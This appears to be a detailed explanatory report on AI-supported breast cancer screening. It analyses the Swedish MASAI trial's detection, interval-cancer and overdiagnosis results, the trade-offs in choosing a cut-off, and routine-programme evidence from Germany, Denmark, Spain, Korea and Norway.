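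At those rates, replacing the second reader for 10,000 women saves 10,000 minutes, or 167 hours. If arbitration rises by 15 percentage points, as in the Australian simulation, the 1,500 extra consensus cases take 312 hours. With the measured times instead, the programme would save 114 hours and spend 138, so it would lose time on either estimate. If a single radiologist settled each disagreement in two minutes, the extra cases would take only 50 hours. A programme can therefore make this design save time by spending less reader time on each arbitration or by choosing a cut-off that causes fewer disagreements.

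Extra recalls are the larger risk for triage. In the example, triage saves 150 hours (9,000 minutes). At one hour per recall, 150 extra recalls would use all of that time and raise the recall rate from 2.0% to 3.5%. In MASAI, the AI arm had only 44 more recalls, which added about 44 hours of work, compared with about 615 hours saved on reading and consensus at one minute per reading.

Hovda and colleagues report that reading screening mammograms in Norway took 6.5 full-time years of work in 2024, only 9% of the capacity of the country's breast radiologists, who also examine women with symptoms. Replacing one of the two readers of each mammogram with AI would save 3.3 years of work, but if AI also raised the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take 4.6 years of work. The researchers suggest that the main benefit of AI may be finding more cancers.

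The readings that AI removes take less time than the others. In the German study, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 67 seconds on other examinations. At those speeds, a programme that tagged 60% of examinations normal and stopped reading them would cut its readings by 60% but its reading time by only about 47%.

### Choosing the cut-off

Every design except the simple prompt needs at least one cut-off, a score at which an examination is handled differently. To see the effect of moving the cut-off, suppose again that 10,000 women attend and 70 have cancer. In this simplified, invented example, the software scores examinations from 0 to 100 and the programme recalls every woman whose score is at or above the cut-off.

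| Cut-off | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 200 | 42 | 28 | 158 |
| 75 | 500 | 56 | 14 | 444 |
| 50 | 1,500 | 63 | 7 | 1,437 |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 75 finds 14 more cancers but adds 286 false positives, about 20 for each extra cancer. Lowering it again to 50 finds only 7 more and adds 993 false positives, about 142 for each. The ratio rises because the cancers that are easy to detect already score high, while the faint ones score in the same range as most healthy women.

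The figures in the table can be measured, but choosing a row also requires a judgement about how many extra false positives are acceptable to find one more cancer. A programme willing to accept 10 should stay at 90, one willing to accept 50 should choose 75, and one willing to accept 200 should choose 50. In the Norwegian model by Groeneweg and colleagues, a false alarm takes away about two weeks of healthy life, so 20 false alarms take away about nine months and 142 nearly five and a half years. Whether finding one more cancer justifies that loss depends on how many of the extra cancers would have become dangerous, and on how much weight a society gives to many small harms against one large one. Better software would improve the figures in every row but would not remove the need to choose.

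Real programmes face smaller versions of this choice, because radiologists filter the alarms. Sossavi and colleagues report a Danish simulation of AI as second reader with two cut-offs. The lower cut-off found 5.53 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 3.36% of women, while the higher one found 5.13 and recalled 2.71%. Per 10,000 women, the lower cut-off therefore found four more cancers and led to 65 more recalls, or about 16 extra recalls per extra cancer. Double reading did better than both, with 5.74 cancers per 1,000 women and 2.70% recalled.

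With triage, a lower cut-off gives more women a second reader but saves less of radiologists' time. If MASAI had assigned two readers to mammograms scoring 8 or 9 as well as those scoring 10, radiologists would have made 6,351 more readings, and the reduction in readings would have been about 37% instead of 44%. The trial cannot show how many more cancers those second readers would have found.

Manufacturers often set the default cut-offs. MASAI used the vendor's default of double reading for a score of 10. In Germany, Vara set its cut-offs to tag about 60% of examinations and warn about 1.5%. Aberdeen's software came with four settings, ranging from fewest alarms to fewest missed cancers. As a third reader, it would have found 10 extra cancers at the strictest setting and 11 at the next, with about ten more recalls. A health service that accepts a default is choosing a balance between missed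 cancers and false alarms, even if nobody there discussed it.

The share of examinations that a cut-off flags can also change after a programme has chosen it. At the cut-off de Vries and colleagues used in live screening, the Aberdeen software flagged 14.6% of examinations, up from 13.0% in an earlier test at the same centre. The rise could be due to chance or to a change in the X-ray machines' software. The vendor had recommended recalibrating before the study began, but the researchers lacked the time and the necessary approvals, so they kept the old cut-offs and paused all further changes to the machines until the study ended.

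## The Swedish randomised trial: cancers found, cancers missed and false positives

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared AI-supported reading with ordinary reading in live screening of more than 100,000 women. Kristina Lång, a radiologist at Lund University, led it. Live screening shows how radiologists behave when they have a risk score in front of them, whereas simulations on stored mammograms can only estimate what a reading rule would do. In January 2026 MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results, according to Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

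### How the trial worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women attended screening at four sites in south-west Sweden (Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Trelleborg). Their invitation letters described the trial, and only 172 opted out. The ethics authority did not require written consent, and the researchers set no medical exclusions, so the participants closely resemble the women who usually attend screening in that region. The image archive randomly assigned the remaining 105,934 to AI-supported reading or to double reading without AI. After 19 exclusions, mostly women who declined a repeat X-ray or turned out to have lymphoma, the researchers analysed 53,043 women in the AI arm and 52,872 in the control arm.

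The archive assigned each woman to an arm after the radiographer had taken the images, and neither the women nor the radiographers knew the result. The radiologists knew, because they saw risk scores only in the AI arm. Sixteen radiologists, all at one unit in Malmö, read for both arms. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die and read for the control arm on a one to three or the AI arm on a four to six.

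In the AI arm, Transpara version 1.7.0 scored the examinations, and only those scoring 10 had two readers. In the control arm, two radiologists read every examination, but the second could see the first's judgement, as is normal in the region. This makes their judgements less independent than in the German programme, and the trial can't show whether fully independent double reading would have found more cancers.

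The main outcome was the interval cancer rate. Lång and colleagues designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin. They set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, weighing that risk against the reading work that AI would save. At the control arm's eventual rate of 1.76 per 1,000 women, that margin would be about 19 extra interval cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI arm.

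AI-supported reading meets the margin only if the whole 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, lies below 20% more interval cancers than with double reading. The researchers calculated that they needed 100,000 women. They also planned to test whether AI-supported reading led to fewer interval cancers than double reading (superiority).

### The safety check in 2023

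Having one reader for most examinations might have led to missed cancers, so the researchers planned an early check after 80,000 women. They could have halted the trial if the AI arm had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, against the 5 the programme normally found. The next table compares the 2023 results of this check with those for all participants, published in 2025. The 2025 figures include the women in the early check.

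| | AI, 2023 | Double reading, 2023 | AI, 2025 | Double reading, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 39,996 | 40,024 | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 244 | 203 | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 6.1 (5.4–6.9) | 5.1 (4.4–5.8) | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |
| Women recalled | 861 (2.2%) | 817 (2.0%) | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 617 | 614 | 772 | 765 |
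| Positive predictive value of recall | 28.3% | 24.8% | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings | 46,345 | 83,231 | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the 2023 results, the AI arm had found 20% more cancers, with a confidence interval from no difference to 50% more. Lång and colleagues concluded only that detection had not fallen and that the trial could safely continue. The safety threshold was low, since an arm that found a third fewer cancers than double reading could still have met it. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both arms, and radiologists made 44% fewer readings with AI. The researchers estimated that, at 50 readings an hour, this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

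In the early analysis, the software flagged 490 examinations, the top 1.2%, as extra high risk. These contained 136 cancers, or 56% of all those found at screening in the AI arm. Radiologists were instructed to recall all of these women except the obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 189. In the full trial they recalled 39% of 655 flagged women. Recalling the other 400 or so would have raised the number of false positives by about half, if none of them had cancer. The unchanged false positive rate in MASAI therefore depended on radiologists often overruling the software.

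### Which cancers the radiologists found

Among all participants, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported 29% more cancers in the AI arm (confidence interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists recalled 83 more women in that arm, which led to 76 more cancers found and seven more false positives. This is an unusually good ratio. In the invented example of a falling cut-off, each extra cancer came with at least 20 extra false positives.

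Part of the gain in detection came late in the trial. Subtracting the 2023 counts from the 2025 counts leaves 94 cancers among the last 13,000 women in the AI arm (7.2 per 1,000) and 59 among the last 12,800 in the control arm (4.6 per 1,000). Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the software and came to trust it as recalls confirmed its findings. With numbers this small, chance may also explain the late gain, and some of the later diagnoses may belong to women screened before the first analysis.

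The next table breaks down the cancers found at screening. Invasive cancers have grown into the surrounding tissue, whereas in situ cancers have not. Luminal A is a subtype that usually grows slowly and responds to hormone treatment. The other subtypes, including triple-negative and HER2-positive cancers, tend to be more aggressive.

| Cancers found at screening | AI | Double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
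|---|---|---|---|
| In situ | 68 | 45 | 1.51 (1.03–2.19) |
| Invasive | 270 | 217 | 1.24 (1.04–1.48) |
| Invasive, up to 20 mm | 226 | 168 | 1.34 (1.10–1.64) |
| Invasive, over 20 mm | 44 | 48 | 0.91 (0.61–1.38) |
| Invasive, lymph nodes clear | 206 | 160 | 1.28 (1.04–1.58) |
| Invasive, spread to lymph nodes | 60 | 55 | 1.09 (0.75–1.57) |
| Invasive, luminal A | 166 | 137 | 1.21 (0.96–1.51) |
| Invasive, other subtypes | 98 | 77 | 1.27 (0.94–1.71) |
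| Stage 2 or higher | 73 | 76 | 0.96 (0.69–1.32) |

Nearly all the extra cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The number of large or advanced cancers was about the same in both arms, as expected at first with a more sensitive test, because double reading already finds most large tumours. Radiologists found 16 triple-negative cancers, which are hard to treat, with AI and 6 without. The software may do less well with invasive lobular cancer, which often shows only faintly on a mammogram. Radiologists found 31 of these with AI and 40 without, but the confidence interval, from 52% fewer to 23% more, is too wide to show whether the software does worse.

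AI-supported reading found more cancers than double reading in every ten-year age group. It also had a higher false positive rate among women aged 60 and over. Since the overall false positive rates in the two arms were almost equal, the rate must have been lower with AI among younger women.

### Interval cancers and sensitivity

To learn whether AI-supported reading also left fewer cancers undetected, the researchers followed the women for two years and counted the interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues published the result in January 2026. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI arm (1.55 per 1,000 women, 95% confidence interval 1.23–1.92) and 93 in the control arm (1.76 per 1,000, 95% confidence interval 1.42–2.15).

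Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI arm, a sensitivity of 80.5% (76.4–84.2%), and 262 of 355 in the control arm, a sensitivity of 73.8% (68.9–78.3%). If the two methods were equally sensitive, a difference at least as large as this one, 6.7 percentage points, would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Specificity was 98.5% in both arms. In the AI arm, radiologists recalled 772 of the 52,623 women with no known cancer.

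The gain in sensitivity came entirely from invasive cancers. Combining the counts from 2025 and 2026 gives a sensitivity for invasive cancer of 78% with AI (270 of 345) and 71% without (217 of 306). For in situ cancer, sensitivity was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without, although radiologists found 23 more in situ cancers with AI. Only four in situ cancers appeared as interval cancers after double reading, so sensitivity for in situ cancer had almost no room to improve.

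Gommers and colleagues also found higher sensitivity with AI across age groups and levels of breast density. Dense breasts contain more glandular tissue, which can hide tumours because both look white on an X-ray. In women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, as Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*.

### What the 12% figure means

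The fall from 1.76 to 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women is a 12% reduction, and most reports led with that number. AusDoc's headline, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, presents it as an established effect. The Lancet's press release, which ecancer published as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), states that AI-supported mammography reduces cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%. In *MASAI RCT* (2026), published by the manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, chief executive Pieter Kroese says the task is now to make sure women everywhere benefit from AI.

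The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The AI arm had 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, or one fewer for every 4,700 women screened. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range for this difference from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more per 1,000. If the two methods were equal, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time.

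MASAI narrowly established non-inferiority, because the upper limit of its published range, 1.18, is below the margin of 1.20. Applying the usual approximation to the counts reproduces that range. By the same approximation, 84 interval cancers in the AI arm instead of 82 would have raised the upper limit to about 1.21, above the margin. If both arms had had 93, the range would have been about 0.75 to 1.33 and the trial would have failed its main test. So the trial had too few interval cancers to show that two equally good methods were equivalent within 20%, and it met its margin only because the AI arm had somewhat fewer of them.

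Reports also stressed that the AI arm had fewer of the worst interval cancers. The table gives the published counts, and the ranges in its last three rows come from the same approximation.

| Interval cancers | AI | Double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | 0.84 (0.62–1.14) |
| Over 20 mm | 38 | 48 | 0.79 (0.52–1.21) |
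| Subtypes other than luminal A | 43 | 59 | 0.73 (0.49–1.08) |

Every ratio favours AI, though every range includes the possibility of no difference. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive and acknowledge that the study "was not powered to show superiority". Some of the researchers' public statements were less careful than the abstract in The Lancet. In the press release, Lång says that AI-supported screening "led to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers diagnosed in between screenings". *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant but still presents the trial as confirming a role for AI in screening.

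Interval cancers are so rare that, by a standard sample-size calculation, a trial would need more than a million women to show a true 12% reduction with reasonable certainty. Better reading can also prevent only some of them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had an interval cancer, and the radiologists could see signs of cancer in 31%. If the same share applied to the control arm of MASAI, a perfect reader would have prevented about 29 of its 93 interval cancers. The AI arm had 11 fewer, which would be a good result out of a possible 29 if the difference is real.

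### Are the extra cancers overdiagnosed?

Radiologists in the AI arm found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Over the two years, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI arm and 355 in the other, a difference of 65. Randomisation should have given the two arms nearly the same number of women with cancer. Some of the gap may be chance, but probably not all of it, because the 18% excess has a confidence interval of roughly 2% to 36%. The rest are cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening, or that nobody would ever have noticed.

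Lång and colleagues raised this concern themselves in 2023, when the AI arm had 60 in situ cancers and the control arm had 38. Software may be especially sensitive to calcifications, the usual sign of in situ disease. In one American study, older computer-aided detection increased the number of in situ cancers found, without a parallel rise in invasive cancers.

Hernström and colleagues answered by citing the cancers' grades, which describe how abnormal the cells look. Radiologists found three cases of low-grade DCIS, the form most likely to be harmless, in each arm. They found 20 cases of high-grade DCIS, which is likely to become invasive, in the control arm and 32 in the AI arm. For intermediate-grade DCIS the figures were 20 and 29, and the researchers accept that these nine extra cases could add to overdiagnosis.

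This is good evidence against the worst fear, that the software mostly adds low-grade DCIS, but it doesn't cover the invasive cancers, which make up most of the increase. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I (100 with AI and 67 without), the slowest-growing kind, which can also be overdiagnosed.

The table combines the cancers found at screening with the interval cancers to show where the 65 extra diagnoses lie. Each cell gives the AI arm first and the control arm second.

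| Type of cancer | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Total | Excess with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, subtypes other than luminal A | 98 and 77 | 43 and 59 | 141 and 136 | 5 |
| Other invasive, mostly luminal A | 172 and 140 | 32 and 30 | 204 and 170 | 34 |
| In situ | 68 and 45 | 7 and 4 | 75 and 49 | 26 |
| All | 338 and 262 | 82 and 93 | 420 and 355 | 65 |

The total number of aggressive cancers, counting those found at screening and those found later, was almost the same in both groups. Radiologists using AI found 21 more at screening and 16 fewer turned up later, as one would expect if AI brought forward the diagnosis of cancers that were about to cause symptoms. Radiologists using AI also found 55 more slower invasive and in situ cancers at screening, but there were no fewer interval cancers of these types. The counts are small enough that chance may have shaped both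 patterns. Slow cancers also rarely cause symptoms within two years, so finding more of them would hardly change the interval cancer rate in that time, whether or not they were dangerous in the long run.

Overdiagnosis also affects the sensitivity estimate. If all 65 extra cancers were harmless, excluding them would lower sensitivity in the AI arm to 273 of 355, or about 77%, against 74% with double reading, and most of the measured gain would disappear. This extreme case is unlikely, because the AI arm found ten more triple-negative cancers and 12 more high-grade DCIS cases.

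The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel interprets the predominance of small, invasive, node-negative tumours as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. These tumour types make some benefit likely, but an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would also be small and node-negative, so these features can't distinguish benefit from overdiagnosis.

Fewer advanced cancers in the AI arm at the next screening round would suggest a real benefit, while a lasting excess of cancers would suggest overdiagnosis. Lång told Allegretto that the team plans to study that round. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier mammograms. In addition, it is running the software on the control arm's images to compare how radiologists with and without AI read examinations of similar risk.

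### One centre, one product and two years

Critics and researchers agree on most of the trial's limits. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Could Help Doctors Spot Hard-to-Detect Signs of Breast Cancer* quotes Sowmiya Moorthie of the charity Cancer Research UK, who points out that the results come from a single centre. The women had their X-rays at four sites, but the same sixteen radiologists read all the images. Every site used the same make of mammography machine. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, and they note that up to 35% of the population invited has an immigrant background.

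The Swedish programme also differs from many others in Europe. It invites women from the age of 40, and 38% of the trial's participants were under 50. About half of these were under 45, an age at which the European guidelines advise against screening. Swedish radiologists recall few women, about 2% in this trial compared with 3.8% in the German control group. Radiologists elsewhere who recall women more readily might also accept more of the software's false alarms.

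The researchers acknowledge that the radiologists' experience also limits the findings. Fourteen of the sixteen had read screening mammograms for more than five years, and less experienced readers tend to raise more false alarms. In MASAI, over 90% of the examinations in the AI arm had only one reader, so the result depends heavily on each reader's skill. Lång and colleagues write that programmes will probably have to revise the qualifications they require for single reading with AI.

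The trial tested one version of one product, and manufacturers update their software. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared Transpara 1.7 with the newer 2.1 on archived mammograms. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, and to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the old version. The update would send more of the detectable cancers to two readers, but these results give no reason to expect fewer interval cancers. The MASAI team is storing its mammograms so that researchers can test later versions against the known outcomes.

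No second randomised trial has yet confirmed the size of the effect. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review from September 2026, pooled MASAI with two prospective studies that were not randomised. The pooled result was 13% more cancers found, with a range from 17% fewer to 55% more. The reviewers advise against using that figure because the studies addressed different questions. Hernström and colleagues think MASAI's larger gain may come from the software it used, or from showing radiologists both scores and marks while they read the mammograms.

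The trial can't show whether AI-supported reading saves lives. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that breast cancer deaths were not an outcome in any of the three analyses. In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, Lång calls the interval cancer rate "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". This is reasonable, since interval cancers are more often aggressive and women with them do worse. But it supports a claim about lives only if interval cancers fell, and the trial did not establish that they did. The Live Science article nevertheless states that AI has now been shown to improve the outcomes of patients with breast cancer. Wendie Berg, an American breast radiologist who calls the trial an excellent use of AI, cautions in Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (2026) that it covered only one round of screening and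 that the benefits may not last.

Researchers also differ on what adopting the system would require. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lång says it is fairly easy to get started, because a programme mainly has to connect the software to its existing IT systems. In Farrant's *AI may help detect aggressive breast cancers earlier, researchers say* (2026), University of Edinburgh researcher Olga Oikonomidou warns that AI systems differ widely, need tests as rigorous as those for medicines and are not a cheap alternative. The Lund team has not yet published its cost-effectiveness analysis based on the trial's own data.

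### Funding and interests

The Swedish Cancer Society, the Confederation of Regional Cancer Centres and the Swedish government funded MASAI and had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. The manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, gave technical support but no funding. Lång has sat on an advisory board for Siemens Healthineers, which makes mammography machines, and has received a lecture fee from the drug company AstraZeneca. Solveig Hofvind, a co-author, headed Norway's screening programme, which has a research agreement with ScreenPoint.

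Two of the researchers, Lång and Ingvar Andersson, read mammograms for the trial as part of their clinical work. Lång also knew the 2023 results before recruitment ended, while the other radiologists did not. Investigators who hope a method will work may read more attentively when they use it, and they could not be blinded to whether they were using it. The final diagnoses are harder to influence because they rest on pathology reports and the regional cancer registry. Outsiders can't easily check how much individual readers affected the results, because Swedish data protection rules keep participants' individual records private and the researchers share only aggregated data on request.

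## Results in routine programmes and other populations

Programmes outside the MASAI trial have used AI in live screening with different software, machines and ways of dividing the reading. Most comparisons from these programmes did not assign women at random, so something other than AI might explain their results.

### Germany: radiologists chose when to use AI

The largest study, PRAIM, by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. It involved 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers. For each examination, a radiologist could open the images in Vara's viewer, which showed the "normal" tags and the warnings, or in the site's existing viewer. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers reported through Vara's viewer. This put 260,739 women in the AI group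 and 201,079 in the control group. For 59% of the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI.

The table gives the main results after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' choices.

| | With AI | Without AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| In situ cancers (DCIS) per 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.8 | +67.6% (+29.6% to +116.8%) |
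| Invasive cancers per 1,000 | 5.2 | 4.8 | +7.8% (−4.3% to +21.3%) |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 17.9% | 14.9% | +3.0 points (1.5 to 4.6) |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 10.4 | 9.6 | +8.2% (−0.4% to +17.6%) |
| Biopsies that found cancer | 64.5% | 59.2% | +5.3 points (1.3 to 9.4) |

Radiologists using AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women without recalling more women. About 60% of the extra cancers were DCIS, a larger share than in MASAI, where 23 of the 76 extra cancers were in situ, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern here. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years to see whether interval cancers fell.

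Much of the gain came from the warnings. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings displayed, just under half. These led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38% of the women recalled after a warning had cancer. The 204 cancers come to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, which is close to the adjusted gain of 1.0 and doesn't depend on a comparison with the control group. This figure probably overstates the benefit a little, because the other reader may have noticed some of the same cancers. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, and when the study was published it was not yet known how many of those women had cancer.

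The "normal" tag may have led radiologists to miss a few cancers. Among women whose examinations the software tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference, but so could radiologists looking less carefully at tagged examinations.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading an examination tagged "normal", 30 seconds on one without a tag or warning, and 99 seconds on one that the software rated highly suspicious. The researchers could not time the control group, so the study doesn't show whether AI saved time overall. They calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal", detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. Radiologists in the AI group recalled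 1,905 women with a "normal" tag, and only 20 of them had cancer.

### What the radiologists' choice did to the comparison

Radiologists could choose which viewer to use for each examination, which could have invalidated the study's comparison. Because the worklist showed the "normal" tags, some radiologists read all the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to the old one for the rest. They switched because the old viewer could enlarge all four images together, a feature Vara added only during the study, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly if everyone had marked the images in the same program. Examinations likely to show cancer therefore became concentrated in the control group. The software had tagged 59.4% of examinations in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

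Even a small imbalance of this kind can create a large gap in detection. According to *PRAIM Studie*, if radiologists used AI for 66.8% of one kind of examination and 61.7% of the other, the gap would be 13.6% even if AI had no effect.

The researchers replaced their original analysis with one that weighted the examinations. They first estimated how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had a "normal" tag. If a pair of radiologists read 80 of 100 tagged examinations with AI, each of those 80 gets a weight of 0.2, and each of the 20 read without AI gets 0.8. Both sets add up to 16, so this pair's tagged examinations count equally in the two groups. Radiologists who always or never used the AI have almost no effect on the result.

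Without the weighting, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a gain of about 8% instead of 17.6%. The recall rate was also higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, presumably because the radiologists who used AI most also tended to recall more women. The finding that AI didn't raise recalls therefore depends on the weighting.

The researchers tested the adjustment by trying different statistical methods, adjusting for each radiologist separately, and adding age, breast density and screening round. The gain in detection stayed between about 17% and 19%. They also replaced the AI in the model with a placebo that could have no effect, and the estimated effect was 0.8%, close to the expected zero. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so this check could not rule out a remaining bias of about 10%.

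The adjustment also uses only two categories of examination, tagged normal and not tagged. Among examinations without the tag, the software rated 3.7% highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. The AI group may therefore have included slightly more women with cancer than the weighting accounts for, though weighting by radiologist could have removed some of this difference.

Vara's commercial interest is another reason to treat the results with caution. The company funded the study and helped design it, collect and interpret the data, and write the article. Three authors were Vara employees with stock options, and five others were radiologists who took part in the study as Vara customers. Alexander Katalinic, the senior academic author, had received consulting and speaking fees from Vara. However, researchers at the University of Lübeck did the statistical analysis, and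 the team has published its code and anonymised data, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. The MASAI team could not share as much under Swedish data protection rules.

### Denmark: before and after

The Capital Region of Denmark introduced AI across its whole screening programme on 18 November 2021, so its radiologists could not choose which women's mammograms to read with it. After the change, one radiologist instead of two read the mammograms that Transpara scored as low-risk, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared 60,751 women screened in the year before the change with 58,246 screened in the eleven months after it.

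Cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women, while recalls fell from 3.09% to 2.46% and false positives from 2.39% to 1.63%. The positive predictive value of recall rose from 22.6% to 33.6%. Radiologists made 33.5% fewer readings. About half of the extra cancers were in situ, close to the German proportion.

However, women in the later group had also waited longer since their previous mammogram, a median of 993 days instead of 845. The wait was 18% longer, and detection also rose by 18%. If cancers accumulate steadily between screenings, the longer wait alone could explain much of the rise, but not all of it, because some of the additional cancers would have caused symptoms before the screening.

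*Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026), a presentation by the head of the region's programme, compares women who had waited equally long. Among those who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 before AI and 9.6 after, which supports an effect of AI. But most women screened with AI had waited longer than 2.66 years. Among women who had waited that long, the rates were 6.6 before AI and 7.7 after, and the group screened before AI was so small that its confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 12.5.

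The fall in recalls also looks smaller over a longer period. Vejborg gives a recall rate of 2.5% for the region's previous screening round, from 2018 to 2020. The rate was 3.09% in the year before AI and returned to about the earlier level, 2.46%, with AI, so it is difficult to say how much of the fall the software caused. Women with a history of breast cancer made up about 4.6% of those included in both periods, so this group can't explain the difference in recall rates.

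In February 2026, more than four years after the region adopted AI, Vejborg still listed data on interval cancers as the next step. Without those data, the Danish figures show only that detection held up while radiologists did a third less reading, which was the programme's stated goal.

### Spain, Korea and Norway

Spanish radiologists have used AI with both ordinary two-dimensional mammograms and tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* compared screening before and after AI was introduced. Radiologists detected 5.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the 11,998 done without AI, and 3.2 more per 1,000 with it. The recall rate, already high at 5.4%, rose by 0.7 percentage points.

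In a larger Spanish study, published in Nature Medicine in March 2026, Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba and colleagues tested a workflow in which nobody read the examinations that the software classified as low-risk. The abstract, on the website of France's Institut national du cancer (2026), reports that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. Recalls rose by 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%), so the workflow did not meet the researchers' criterion that recall be no worse.

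Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, notes that the positive predictive value held steady. This is because detection and recalls grew by almost the same proportion, so about 15% more women had a false alarm. All of the change came from two-dimensional mammograms, where radiologists found 1.6 more cancers and recalled about 13 more women per 1,000. Both rates stayed the same with tomosynthesis.

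Korea's national programme uses one reader, so AI there can support the radiologist, but there is no second reader for it to replace. The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a prospective study at several Korean centres, in which radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, a gain of 13.8%. Recall didn't change significantly. The gain is not directly comparable with the Swedish 29%, because the Korean study compared AI support with a single reader, who misses more cancers than two do.

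Norway may provide the second randomised result. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* page describes a trial comparing AI combined with radiologists against fully independent double reading, which MASAI could not do. BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, gives a target of 150,000 women and says the main data collection is planned to end on 30 November 2026. Two radiologists read examinations scoring 8 to 10, and those scoring above 9.8 go to the consensus meeting whatever the readers decide. The double-reading rule is more cautious than MASAI's. The review also lists randomised trials in the United States (400,000 women) and Czechia (8,000) that have enrolled but not reported.

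### Why false positives fell in some programmes and not in others

The next table compares the studies. The German false positives are the adjusted recalls minus the cancers found, and the earlier Spanish ones are calculated the same way.

| Programme | Design | Workflow with AI | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI | False positives per 1,000, without and with AI | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
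| Sweden (MASAI) | Randomised trial | One reader for scores 1–9, two for 10 | 5.0 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 14.6 | 44% fewer |
| Germany (PRAIM) | Radiologists chose | Two readers, one or both with tags and warnings | 5.7 and 6.7 | 32.6 and 30.7 | Same |
| Denmark | Before and after | One reader for low scores, two for the rest | 7.0 and 8.2 | 23.9 and 16.3 | 33.5% fewer |
| Spain, earlier study | Before and after | Radiologists with AI support | 5.8 and 9.0 | 48 and 52 | No figure |
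| Spain, 2026 | Prospective study | No reader for low scores | 6.3 and 7.3 | About 15% more with AI | 63.6% fewer |
| Korea (AI-STREAM) | Prospective study | One reader with AI support | 5.0 and 5.7 | Recall about the same | Same |

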